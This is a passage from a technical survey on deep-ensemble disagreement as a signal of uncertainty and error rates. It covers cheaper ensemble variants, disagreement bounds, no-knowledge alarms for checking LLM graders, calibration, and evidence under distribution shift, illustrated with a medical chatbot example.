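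Shared error is the more serious problem, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show how it distorts both parts of the score. They trained a deep ensemble on points from a known curve that was hard to learn but almost noise-free on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting overly complicated functions, led all the members to miss the curve on the left in a similar way, so their disagreement there stayed low even though their predictions were wrong. The estimated data uncertainty was too high because each network treated its systematic error as noise. A developer reading these numbers would conclude that the cases on the left were inherently unpredictable, when a better model could have predicted them almost exactly.

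Jiménez and colleagues also point out that members of a deep ensemble learn from the same examples, so their disagreement reflects chance in the training process but not chance in which examples the developer collected. This omission may be tolerable, because chance in training appears to be the larger source of uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports this result after separating the two sources by resampling the data. But neither source includes errors that persist regardless of the starting weights and the sample.

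### Cheaper ensembles and what they cost

A deep ensemble of five models needs about five times as much computation and storage as a single model. Training the members side by side saves time but requires five times the hardware. For a large language model, building such an ensemble would mean repeating the most expensive part of development four times. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let members share weights, training or both.

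The table gives the approximate computing resources each method needs for five members, as multiples of what a single model needs. These figures follow from how each method works, and actual running times also depend on the hardware.

| Method | What differs between members | Training | Running | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | All weights | 5× | 5× | 5× |
| Branching halfway through training | Second half of training | 3× | 5× | 5× |
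| Snapshots | Moment in one training run | About 1× | 5× | 5× |
| Dropout at prediction time | Units switched off | 1× | 5× | 1× |
| Shared weights | Small multipliers on common weights | 1× to 5× | Up to 5× | Just over 1× |
| Last-layer ensemble | Final layer | Just over 1× | Just over 1× | Just over 1× |
| LoRA-Ensemble | Small adapters on one model | 5× one fine-tuning run | 1× to 5× | Just over 1× |

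**Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Developers normally use it only during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one unit. If they leave it on afterwards and run the same input five times, they get five slightly different answers. This works on any network trained with dropout and needs no extra training. The drawback is that the variants stay close to the original network. Fort and colleagues mapped the variants' predictions and found that they clustered around those of the original network and did not overlap with those of separately trained networks.

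**Snapshots** are copies of one network saved at different points of a single training run. The developer periodically raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that the network leaves its valley in the loss landscape. She then lowers the rate, lets the network settle and saves a copy. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes such sequential methods as attempts to imitate the variety that separate starts provide. The imitation seems imperfect, because Fort and colleagues found that networks from a related method, which also raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles, were less varied than separately started ones. They also showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no house numbers. The disagreement was 0.384 for networks from independent runs and 0.153 for networks from within one run, even without any change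 in how the networks were trained.

With branching, members share the early part of training and then continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models this way and found that the loss of disagreement follows a simple rule:

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Sharing the first half of training among five members reduces the compute needed from 5 to 3 times that of a single model, but loses about 63% of the disagreement between them. Sharing only the first tenth reduces it to 4.6 times and loses about 31%. The early steps of training apparently determine much of what a network later gets right and wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this only on small models, so the exact numbers may not hold for commercial ones.

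**Shared-weight ensembles** such as BatchEnsemble keep one common set of weights and give each member two short lists of multipliers, one for the rows and one for the columns of each weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, each member adds only 2,000 numbers. This saves memory, but the developer still has to compute every member's answer. The method does not suit every network design. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports results for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. BatchEnsemble classified 68.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.6% for a single transformer.

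**Last-layer ensembles** share the most computation among their members. One network processes the input once, and several small final layers, called heads, each turn the result into an answer. Because the heads are so small, the whole ensemble takes little more computation than one model. But the heads all work from the same internal description of the input, so they can end up computing nearly the same function. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis et al., 2026) measured how much the members' predictions varied on familiar images. The variance was 0.00005 for heads penalised for having similar weights, 0.0093 for heads penalised for responding alike, and 0.0221 for a deep ensemble of ten networks.

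More disagreement is useful only if it reflects gaps in what the members have learned. Gillis and colleagues report that their penalty did not reduce accuracy. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalised similarity between whole language models, disagreement rose mainly because the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. A developer who penalises similarity should therefore check that each member is still as accurate as before.

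**LoRA-Ensemble** is the most practical of these options for a developer who starts with a large pre-trained model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. Each member m has its own correction:

W_m = W₀ + B_m × A_m.

If W₀ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the thin matrices have a width of 8, each member adds 8 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. Mühlematter and colleagues compared 16 such members with 16 full copies of the model. The LoRA version needed about 14 times fewer weights and 9 times less memory, and it ran more than 5 times faster on single images. Compared with a single model, it needed roughly 1.1 times the weights, 1.8 times the memory and at most 3.2 times the running time, assuming the full copies run one after another. Both versions took about the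 same time to train, but this was only fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task.

Mühlematter and colleagues also report that their LoRA members were more diverse than the full copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reach a much less favourable result, mainly because they compared LoRA members with language models trained separately from the beginning. The full copies in the LoRA-Ensemble study had all started from the same pre-trained model, so they shared most of their training history too. According to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' rule, full copies that branched off after 62.5% of training kept about 30% of the disagreement between independent models. LoRA members from the same point kept a quarter to a half of that, or roughly 8% to 15%.

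For the medical chatbot, five adapters on one language model would require a manageable amount of compute, but all five would share the same pre-training. If the model had wrongly learned during pre-training that the woman's two medicines are safe together, the adapters would probably all repeat the error. Asking a single model the same question several times takes even less compute, but every reply comes from the same weights.

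## What does disagreement prove without calibration?

When two models give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The developer can conclude this without having a calibrated model or knowing the right answer. It leads to a limited guarantee about error rates.

### The disagreement bound

Suppose the developer puts 200 questions about drug interactions to two models, which must answer "safe" or "not safe", and they differ on 30. Each of those 30 questions involves at least one error, so the two models together make at least 30 errors. If each had made fewer than 15, the total would be below 30, so one of them is wrong at least 15 times. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and D is the share of questions on which the models differ, then

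e₁ + e₂ ≥ D, and the larger of the two error rates is at least D/2.

The proof uses only the fact that two different answers cannot both be right. It doesn't depend on how the developer trained the models or how far the questions are from the training data. The bound therefore holds under any distribution shift, unlike the standard guarantee of conformal prediction.

The bound applies only to the 200 questions. For future questions of the same kind, the developer has to allow for chance. The 95% interval for the long-run disagreement rate is about 11% to 21%, so she can be fairly sure that the two models' average error rate is at least 5%. If users start asking different questions, she can count disagreements again without a pharmacist's help.

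In a larger ensemble, at least as many models are wrong on a question as there are models outside the largest group that agrees. If four of five models call the painkiller safe and one warns against it, at least one model is wrong, but the four that agree could be the wrong ones.

The bound does not show which model made the errors, so disagreement can prove that an ensemble contains a wrong answer but not that the user sees one. If the chatbot shows users only the first model's answers, that model may have made all 30 errors or none. A majority vote has the same problem, since the majority could be right every time the members split.

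Nor does the bound limit how many errors there are. With two possible answers, exactly one model is wrong on each disagreement, so

e₁ + e₂ = D + 2S,

where S is the share of questions on which both models are wrong. In the example, S could be anything from 0 to 170 of the 200 questions, so the two models could have made between 30 and 370 errors. If they had agreed on every question, they could both have been right every time or wrong every time. The developer could rule out the worst cases if she knew that shared errors were rare, but language models often make the same mistakes.

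The bound also holds only when the question has a single correct answer. "Take them with food" and "take them two hours apart" might both be acceptable advice, so with free text the developer should count replies as disagreeing only if they contradict each other.

### The ambiguity decomposition

A similar result holds for numerical predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used the term ambiguity for the variation among the members' outputs. If f_m is the prediction of member m, f̄ is the members' average and y is the true value, then

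(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_m − y)² − average of (f_m − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity. This follows from writing each member's error as (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and squaring it. Averaging the squares over the members eliminates the cross term, because deviations from an average sum to zero.

A squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. We can calculate this minimum without knowing the right answers. The three networks that predicted 3, 6 and 9 hours for a dose of the painkiller have an ambiguity of 6, so their average squared error is at least 6, whatever the true duration is.

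| True duration | Members' average squared error | Ambiguity | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 hours | 202 | 6 | 196 |

The ambiguity is the same in all three rows, although the ensemble is exactly right in one and 14 hours off in another. The decomposition also implies that if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the smaller error, because more of their errors cancel out.

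To estimate the ensemble's error, the developer also needs to know how wrong the members are. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed combining the ambiguity, which measures how much the members disagree, with cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The developer can measure ambiguity on inputs without known right answers, but cross-validation requires those answers. If new inputs differ from the data used for cross-validation, its results may no longer apply.

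### No-knowledge alarms

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other language models, which raises the question of who checks the graders. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes a check that needs no answer key:

1. The developer sets a required accuracy, such as more than 50% right on each type of answer.
2. She counts how often each grader gave each possible grade.
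3. She goes through every possible make-up of the answer key. With 25 items and three grades, there are 351 ways to divide the items among the grades.
4. For each one, she checks whether all the graders could have met the requirement, given the grades they handed out.
5. If no answer key would allow this, the alarm goes off.

If a correct answer key exists, an alarm always means that at least one grader is below the requirement, though the developer does not learn which.

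*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example in which three older models graded 281 answers to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. Suppose both models were right more than half the time on incorrect answers and more than half the time on correct ones. Mistral Large found at most 27 incorrect answers, so there were at most 53 in total. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, so at most 93 were correct and at least 188 were incorrect. No answer key can satisfy both limits, so the assumption must be false for at least one of the models, and the alarm goes off.

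The real answer key shows that both models had failed. Mistral Large caught 26 of 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 21 of 44 correct ones. When the third grader, Claude Haiku, replaced GPT-4 Turbo, the alarm did not go off, even though Mistral Large was just as poor as before. This was because the new pair's grades were compatible with a possible answer key, although not with the real one.

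#### The 25 comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 example uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one or declare a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. Votes by other human experts served as the answer key.

The two graders disagreed on 9 items, so they made at least 9 errors between them, and one made at least 5. One actually made 11 errors and the other 10. The disagreements account for between 9 and 18 of these 21 errors, which leaves between 3 and 12 on the 16 items where the graders agreed. Each shared wrong answer counts as two errors, so both graders were wrong on between 2 and 6 of those items. The full tables show that the number was exactly 5, and a developer who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed them all.

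Suppose she requires each grader to get at least 21 of 25 grades right. Each may then make at most 4 errors, or 8 together, but the 9 disagreements mean at least 9 errors, so the alarm goes off. If she requires only 20, the graders may make 10 errors together, and the alarm stays silent. The graders actually got 14 and 15 right, far below either requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel makes a stronger claim for these items, that the alarm goes off even if each grader only has to be right more than half the time on each type of grade. His own counts contradict this. Suppose the answer key had 6 wins for the first chatbot, 16 for the second and 3 ties. One grader could then have been right on 5, 10 and 3 of these, and the other on 4, 16 and 3. Both would be right more than 60% of the time on every type of grade, so the alarm should not go off. The mistake affects this example but not the logic of the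 method, as the arithmetic case shows.

The alarm becomes more sensitive if the developer compares the grades item by item instead of only counting them. For example, two graders might each declare 10 wins for the first chatbot and 10 ties, but never agree on an item. An alarm based on totals would not go off, because their totals match. But the graders disagree on all 20 items, so at least one of them is wrong on at least half of them.

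#### What an alarm or its absence means

In a companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, which signals a problem but not its cause. One possible cause is that the questions have no correct answers. MT-Bench's human experts agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, so it's doubtful that every comparison has a correct answer.

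The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the graders are right, because no amount of agreement can rule out that they are all wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues therefore recommend ensembles large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once. This helps only if the members tend to fail on different questions. Adding copies of the same model would enlarge the ensemble without making the alarm more useful.

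### When disagreement equals the error rate

The disagreement bound gives the developer only a minimum error rate, but she would much rather have an estimate. If two networks both have error rate e, they can disagree on any share of inputs from 0 to 2e. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate was usually close to e. They built on work by Nakkiran and Bansal, who had seen the same pattern in networks trained on separate datasets, and showed that it also appears, slightly less exactly, when both networks learn from the same data.

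The table gives their averages over 100 networks for each condition, each trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Difference between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training data | 33.6% | 34.8% |

If this held everywhere, a developer could estimate her model's error rate by training it twice and counting how often the two versions disagree on users' questions. The estimate would be slightly too low for a deep ensemble, whose members share their training data. In most of the tests with shared data, the true error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

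Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by proving that if the ensemble is calibrated, its average disagreement rate equals its members' average error rate. Calibrated here means that the share of members giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. If 80% of the members answer "safe", for example, then "safe" should be right for 80% of such questions.

To prove this for two possible answers, take all the questions on which a share q of a very large ensemble answers "safe". Two randomly chosen members disagree with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), since either one can be the member that answers "safe". If the ensemble is calibrated, "safe" is the right answer to a share q of these questions. A random member is wrong with probability 1 − q when "safe" is right and with probability q when it is not. Its error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which equals the disagreement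 rate.

With q = 80%, the disagreement rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The next table shows the error rate for different shares of questions whose correct answer is "safe".

| "Safe" is right for | Disagreement rate | Average member's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the questions | 32% | 20% |
| 80% (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 0% | 32% | 80% |

The disagreement rate stays at 32% because it depends only on the ensemble members' answers. It matches the error rate in the calibrated case, but the developer cannot tell from it which case she is in.

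For ensembles that are not perfectly calibrated, Jiang and colleagues prove that

|average disagreement rate − average error rate| ≤ calibration error.

This version of the calibration error covers the votes for every possible answer, not just the most popular one. For the networks with different starting weights, this error was 9.8 points, while the real gap was 3 points. It is therefore a rather loose limit on the gap, and the developer can calculate it only if she has the correct answers.

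The theorem also concerns averages over many questions. On a substantial share of individual inputs, networks disagree more often than they err, and on others less often, but these differences cancel out in the average. Even if the overall disagreement rate matched the error rate exactly, the disagreement rate on one woman's question about her painkiller would not be the probability that the answer is wrong.

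### Why the argument is circular

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this approach "is circular". They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. For an 80–20 split, that predicted error is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 32%. The theorem therefore shows little more than that an ensemble predicts its error correctly when its probabilities are correct. The same reasoning works for a single network with calibrated probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues also note.

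This is a serious problem for the Berkeley recommendation. Suppose the developer cannot establish calibration for her chatbot, so she builds an ensemble, finds that its members disagree on 15% of users' questions, and reports an error rate of 15%. That figure is justified only if the ensemble is calibrated on those questions. To check this, she needs the right answers, and she may have turned to an ensemble because she didn't have them. Kirsch and Gal point out that if she had the answers, she could measure the error rate directly.

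Jiang and colleagues accept this point, writing that having to verify calibration with labelled data would defeat the purpose. According to Kirsch and Gal, Jiang and colleagues added this caveat after reading a draft of the reply. They suggest that developers may be able to assume calibration when the inputs resemble the training data. That is plausible, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar questions, where developers most need a fallback.

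Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same ten classes from another source. On both sets, calibration worsened as the members disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The limit on the gap between disagreement and error is therefore loosest for the inputs the developer worries about most.

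In the same experiment, however, the error rate rose almost in a straight line with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge this regularity and say that the calibration measures do not explain it. Disagreement may therefore be useful for ranking inputs by how doubtful they are, even where it is a poor estimate of the error rate.

Jiang and colleagues also found some evidence that the equality can hold under a shift. They trained networks on one of four styles of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks that were first trained on a large general set of photographs, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. This is encouraging, but a developer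 without the correct answers for her data would not know whether her own case was an exception.

### Other assumptions that turn disagreement into an error estimate

A developer can avoid the need for calibration by making another assumption, such as that the models make errors independently. If two models have the same error rate e on yes-or-no questions, independence implies that their disagreement rate is D = 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 15% then gives an error rate of either 8.2% or 91.8%, and the developer can discard the higher figure if she knows that the models do better than guessing. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues derive a solution for three models with different accuracies, which also leaves two candidates.

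The estimate fails if the models share errors. If the two models in the 200-question example were both wrong on 20 of the questions where they agreed, they would have made 30 + 2 × 20 = 70 errors in 400 answers, an average error rate of 17.5%. Their disagreement rate would still be 15%, so the developer would calculate an error rate of 8.2%.

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use disagreement to put an upper limit on a model's error under distribution shift. They criticise earlier methods for relying on quantities such as calibration on the new data, which nobody can determine without labels. Some of those methods are accurate on average but badly underestimate the error for a sizeable fraction of shifts.

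Rosenfeld and Garg train a second model, called a critic, instead of comparing ordinary ensemble members. They train it to agree with the first model on familiar data and to disagree as much as possible on new data. The critic can be very simple, such as a linear function of the features the first model has learned. If even a critic trained to disagree cannot do so much more on the new data than on the familiar data, the first model's error has probably not risen much either.

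Say the first model is wrong on 8% of the old questions, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old questions and 25% of the new ones. Disagreement has risen by 22 points. An error is also a disagreement, between the model and the right answers. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that this disagreement rises by no more than the critic's does, so that

error on new questions ≤ 8% + (25% − 3%) = 30%,

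plus a margin for the limited number of questions. The developer needs right answers for the old questions but not for the new ones.

The method assumes that a simple critic can match the true relationship between inputs and right answers. Rosenfeld and Garg think this is more likely true than false, because earlier research found that simple functions of a network's existing features can be accurate under shift. They report that their condition holds "effectively 100%" of the time in practice. In tests on many natural and artificial shifts, the method gave valid limits but was no more accurate on average than its competitors.

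The evidence for this condition is much stronger than the evidence for independent errors, and the result is an upper limit on the error rate, which is more useful for safety than a minimum. But researchers can confirm the condition only on benchmarks with known answers, and Rosenfeld and Garg call it "fundamentally impossible" to bound error under distribution shift without assumptions. If a new medicine interacts with others in a way the network's features do not capture, the critic may fail to find the disagreement that the right answers would reveal, and the true error rate could be well above 30%.

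## How well do neural-network ensembles detect errors on unfamiliar data?

The members of an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree when they are wrong, so the case for deep ensembles rests on experiments, most of them with image classifiers. Ensembles usually gave more reliable confidence estimates than a single member did, even on images that differed from the training data. But the estimates became less reliable as the images differed more, and methods that need less computation sometimes did as well.

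"Detecting errors" can refer to three tasks:

- Calibration, which matters when users take the confidence figures at face value.
- Ranking, which means giving wrong answers higher uncertainty scores than right ones. A pharmacist with little time could then review the most doubtful answers first, even if the scores are useless as probabilities.
- Detecting unfamiliar inputs, which means telling inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

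The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a score ranks cases or detects unfamiliar inputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that should raise suspicion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that should not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### The evidence that made ensembles the standard

In their original paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on ten numerical prediction datasets and compared the results with published figures for dropout and another approximate Bayesian method. The ensemble had the lowest logarithmic loss on eight datasets and was within the margin of error of the best result on the other two. But its point predictions were less accurate than dropout's on eight of the ten, though often only slightly. On a dataset about energy use, for example,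 the ensemble's typical error was 2.09 and dropout's was 1.66, but the ensemble's logarithmic loss was 1.38 and dropout's was 1.99. The ensemble was better at estimating how far off its predictions might be, which depends mostly on calibration.

On ImageNet, the logarithmic loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Going from one network to five raised the probability given to the right answer by about 16%, measured by the geometric mean over all images (e^(0.959 − 0.809) ≈ 1.16). This improvement reflects both better accuracy and better confidence estimates, so it does not measure calibration alone.

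Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested whether ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no answer could be right. Ideally, the networks would spread their probabilities evenly over the ten digits. The entropy of the predictions on letters rose much faster as the researchers added networks than as they added dropout passes, and dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters. The ensemble's members gave the most similar predictions for the letter I, which looks like a 1. This shows that an ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

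They then mixed digits and letters and measured accuracy only on answers above a chosen confidence level. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high confidence levels, while the ensemble's was much higher. This tests both ranking answers by confidence and detecting unfamiliar inputs, because every answer about a letter counts as an error.

#### The 2019 comparison under shift

A larger comparison under distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), did the most to establish ensembles as the standard. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, dropout, Bayesian methods and temperature scaling, a correction that makes a network less confident in all its predictions. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on distorted versions of the test images. They used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five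 levels of intensity, for a total of 80 conditions per dataset.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. With mild distortion, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. With strong distortion, the ensembles had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under distortion.

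Ovadia and colleagues also found that high-confidence answers from ensembles and dropout were more accurate than those from the other methods, which is evidence about how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors. Five networks achieved most of the ensemble's gain, and increasing the number to 50 helped a little more.

Ensembles did not always perform best. Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits that they had rotated or moved sideways. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, was the least accurate on unaltered digits but had by far the best Brier score on heavily altered ones. When they tested the networks trained on digits with images of letters, most methods made confident predictions.

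High entropy on unfamiliar images does not prove that a method can tell them apart from familiar ones. On photographs of house numbers, which do not belong to any CIFAR-10 class, ensembles had high entropy, as they should, but a single network with temperature scaling had the highest. However, temperature scaling also raises the network's entropy on familiar images.

### Could one larger network do as well?

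Comparing an ensemble with a single member is not quite fair, because the developer could use the same resources for one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) tested whether a larger network would give the same benefits.

They began with disagreement. For a choice between fixed answers, one measure of uncertainty is

U(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)², summed over the possible answers y.

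It is 0 when one answer is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. For an ensemble,

U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + disagreement,

where the disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the possible answers. Suppose three members give probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 that the painkiller is safe. Each member's own uncertainty is 0.095 and that of the averaged prediction is 0.455, so the disagreement is 0.36.

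Abe and colleagues found little evidence that disagreement between ensemble members helps to identify shifted images beyond what the members' average uncertainty already indicates. Members usually disagree more on shifted images, and researchers had taken this as the reason ensembles recognise them. Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, using ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement was almost the same in both groups, and any differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

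Disagreement therefore rises under shift mainly because the individual members become less certain, which a developer could also detect with a single network. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of why ensembles work. Disagreement could still help rank predictions by their risk of error, because Abe and colleagues tested only whether it separates shifted images from familiar ones. Among images on which the members are equally uncertain, the ensemble might make more errors on those with more disagreement.

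They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Finally, they looked at how results on familiar data predict results on shifted data, using 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Single networks follow a regular pattern, in which those that do better on the original test also do better under shift. The ensembles followed the same pattern for accuracy, logarithmic loss, Brier score and calibration error. They performed better under shift than their members did, but no better than a single network with equally good results on familiar data.

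This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that doubling the number of filters (pattern detectors) in their single networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion. But they did not look for a single network that matched the ensemble on familiar images, and their ensembles had ten times as many weights as one member. Both results can be true if simply enlarging a network often isn't enough to match the ensemble's performance.

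Ensembles still have a practical advantage. Abe and colleagues do not dispute that an ensemble beats its members, and they call it a convenient way to improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates. A developer who already has a working design can train it four more times instead of searching for a better one. A larger network, however, requires running only one model for each question. Abe and colleagues' shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how either approach handles inputs outside those classes.

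### Calibrating the members and the ensemble

Averaging makes predictions less confident but usually more accurate. The highest probability in an averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members favour different answers. The table shows how averaging can affect two imaginary ensembles.

| Members | Members' confidence | Members' accuracy | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
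|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| Calibrated on average | 80% | 80% | 76% | 84% |

Averaging reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 points to 2 when the members are overconfident. But it makes the ensemble underconfident by 8 points if the members' confidence already matches their accuracy. So ensembles may have a reputation for good calibration partly because neural networks tend to be overconfident, which averaging offsets.

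*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiéry, 2020) describes this underconfidence in networks trained on small datasets. It also reports that networks trained with mixup, a common technique that blends training images, are typically underconfident even before they are averaged. Averaging them lowers their confidence further.

Their remedy is to combine the ensemble with temperature scaling. A network first computes a raw score z(y) for each answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

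p(y) = e^(z(y)/T) / Σ e^(z(y′)/T), summed over all answers y′.

Normally the temperature T is 1. The network is less confident at higher temperatures. With two possible answers, for example, raising T from 1 to 2 changes a probability of 90% to 75%. The developer picks the temperature at which the network's probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers.

According to Rahaman and Thiéry, the order of averaging and calibrating matters a great deal. If the developer calibrates each member separately and then averages, the ensemble can be underconfident, as in the second row of the table. Calibrating after averaging corrects this underconfidence. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that scaling before averaging works about as well in practice, provided that the developer tunes the scaling for the ensemble as a whole. Unlike scaling afterwards,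 scaling before averaging can change which answer the ensemble ranks first.

A single calibrated network can match an ensemble on familiar data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports calibration errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images of 2.2 points for a single network, 2.1 for an ensemble of five, and 1.5 for the single network after temperature scaling. So a developer may not need an ensemble for calibration if she has enough questions with known answers and users' questions resemble them. An ensemble is more useful on shifted data, where Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling fails, but calibrating the ensemble also requires questions with known answers.

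### Why disagreement can collapse

Kirsch attributes the low disagreement among large networks to the averaging that each one already does internally, and ordinary ensembles show the same effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks, sorts them into ten groups of ten, and treats each group's average as a single model. The variance of an average of ten independent values is a tenth of the variance of one value, so disagreement among the ten averages is only about a tenth of that among individual networks. This happens even though the groups contain the same networks, with the same gaps in what they have learned.

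Kirsch found this collapse in ensembles of ensembles and a similar one in wider single networks, from simple designs to modern image models, including Vision Transformers. Kirsch also recovered some disagreement by splitting a large network into varied sub-models, which suggests that the information is still there but that comparing whole networks does not reveal it.

The effect on each task depends on how disagreement shrinks. If it fell by the same proportion on every input, the inputs would keep their order, so disagreement would rank errors and detect unfamiliar inputs as well as before. The developer would only have to lower the threshold for treating an answer as doubtful. If disagreement fell most on unfamiliar inputs, changing the threshold would not make up for the loss. Calibration can suffer in both cases because smaller disagreement adds less uncertainty to the averaged prediction.

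#### Graph neural networks

Ensemble members can disagree too little even when the networks are of ordinary size. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked points, such as molecules or roads. Each layer combines information about a point with information from its neighbours. The table shows average results for six of the paper's eight datasets. The paper uses a slightly different calibration error for numerical predictions than for classification, so the two sets of calibration figures are not directly comparable.

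| Dataset | Task | Logarithmic loss, one network | Five networks | Calibration error, one network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 14.2 points | 14.1 points |
| Tolokers2 | Classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 7.9 points | 7.7 points |
| MolHIV | Classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Artnetviews | Numbers | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
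| Chameleon | Numbers | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13.7 points | 26.6 points |
| QM9 (5% sample) | Numbers | 0.833 | 0.803 | 56.8 points | 59.5 points |

For classification, the ensembles gave the right answers less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with roughly 20% in the classic image tests. For numerical predictions, the gain was typically about 5%. Calibration improved substantially on only one dataset and got worse on two.

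On a seventh dataset, where the task was to predict traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble did worse than a program that gave the same forecast for every road. Its logarithmic loss was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the program. The ensemble's speed estimates were more accurate, but it was so overconfident that the program gave the true speeds about e^(2.39 − 1.37) = 2.8 times as much probability density.

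Vieira and colleagues traced most of the gains on numerical predictions to better point estimates. When they combined the ensemble's average prediction with the uncertainty estimate of one randomly chosen member, the result was almost as good as the full ensemble on two of the table's three datasets with numerical answers. Doubling the ensemble to ten networks made little difference, and the gain stayed below 3% on deliberately shifted versions of two datasets, even though errors had increased.

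They explain the lack of disagreement with a bound. The members all fit the training points, so they agree there. Because each layer mixes information from neighbouring points, predictions also change little from one point to the next, so disagreement cannot grow quickly away from the training points. If the members fit the training points exactly, then

total disagreement ≤ (ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ limits how much the predictions vary between neighbours on average, E is the least variation needed to fit the training points, and λ measures how well the other points are connected to the training points. Disagreement can therefore be large only if the predictions vary much more than necessary, or if some points are poorly connected to the training data.

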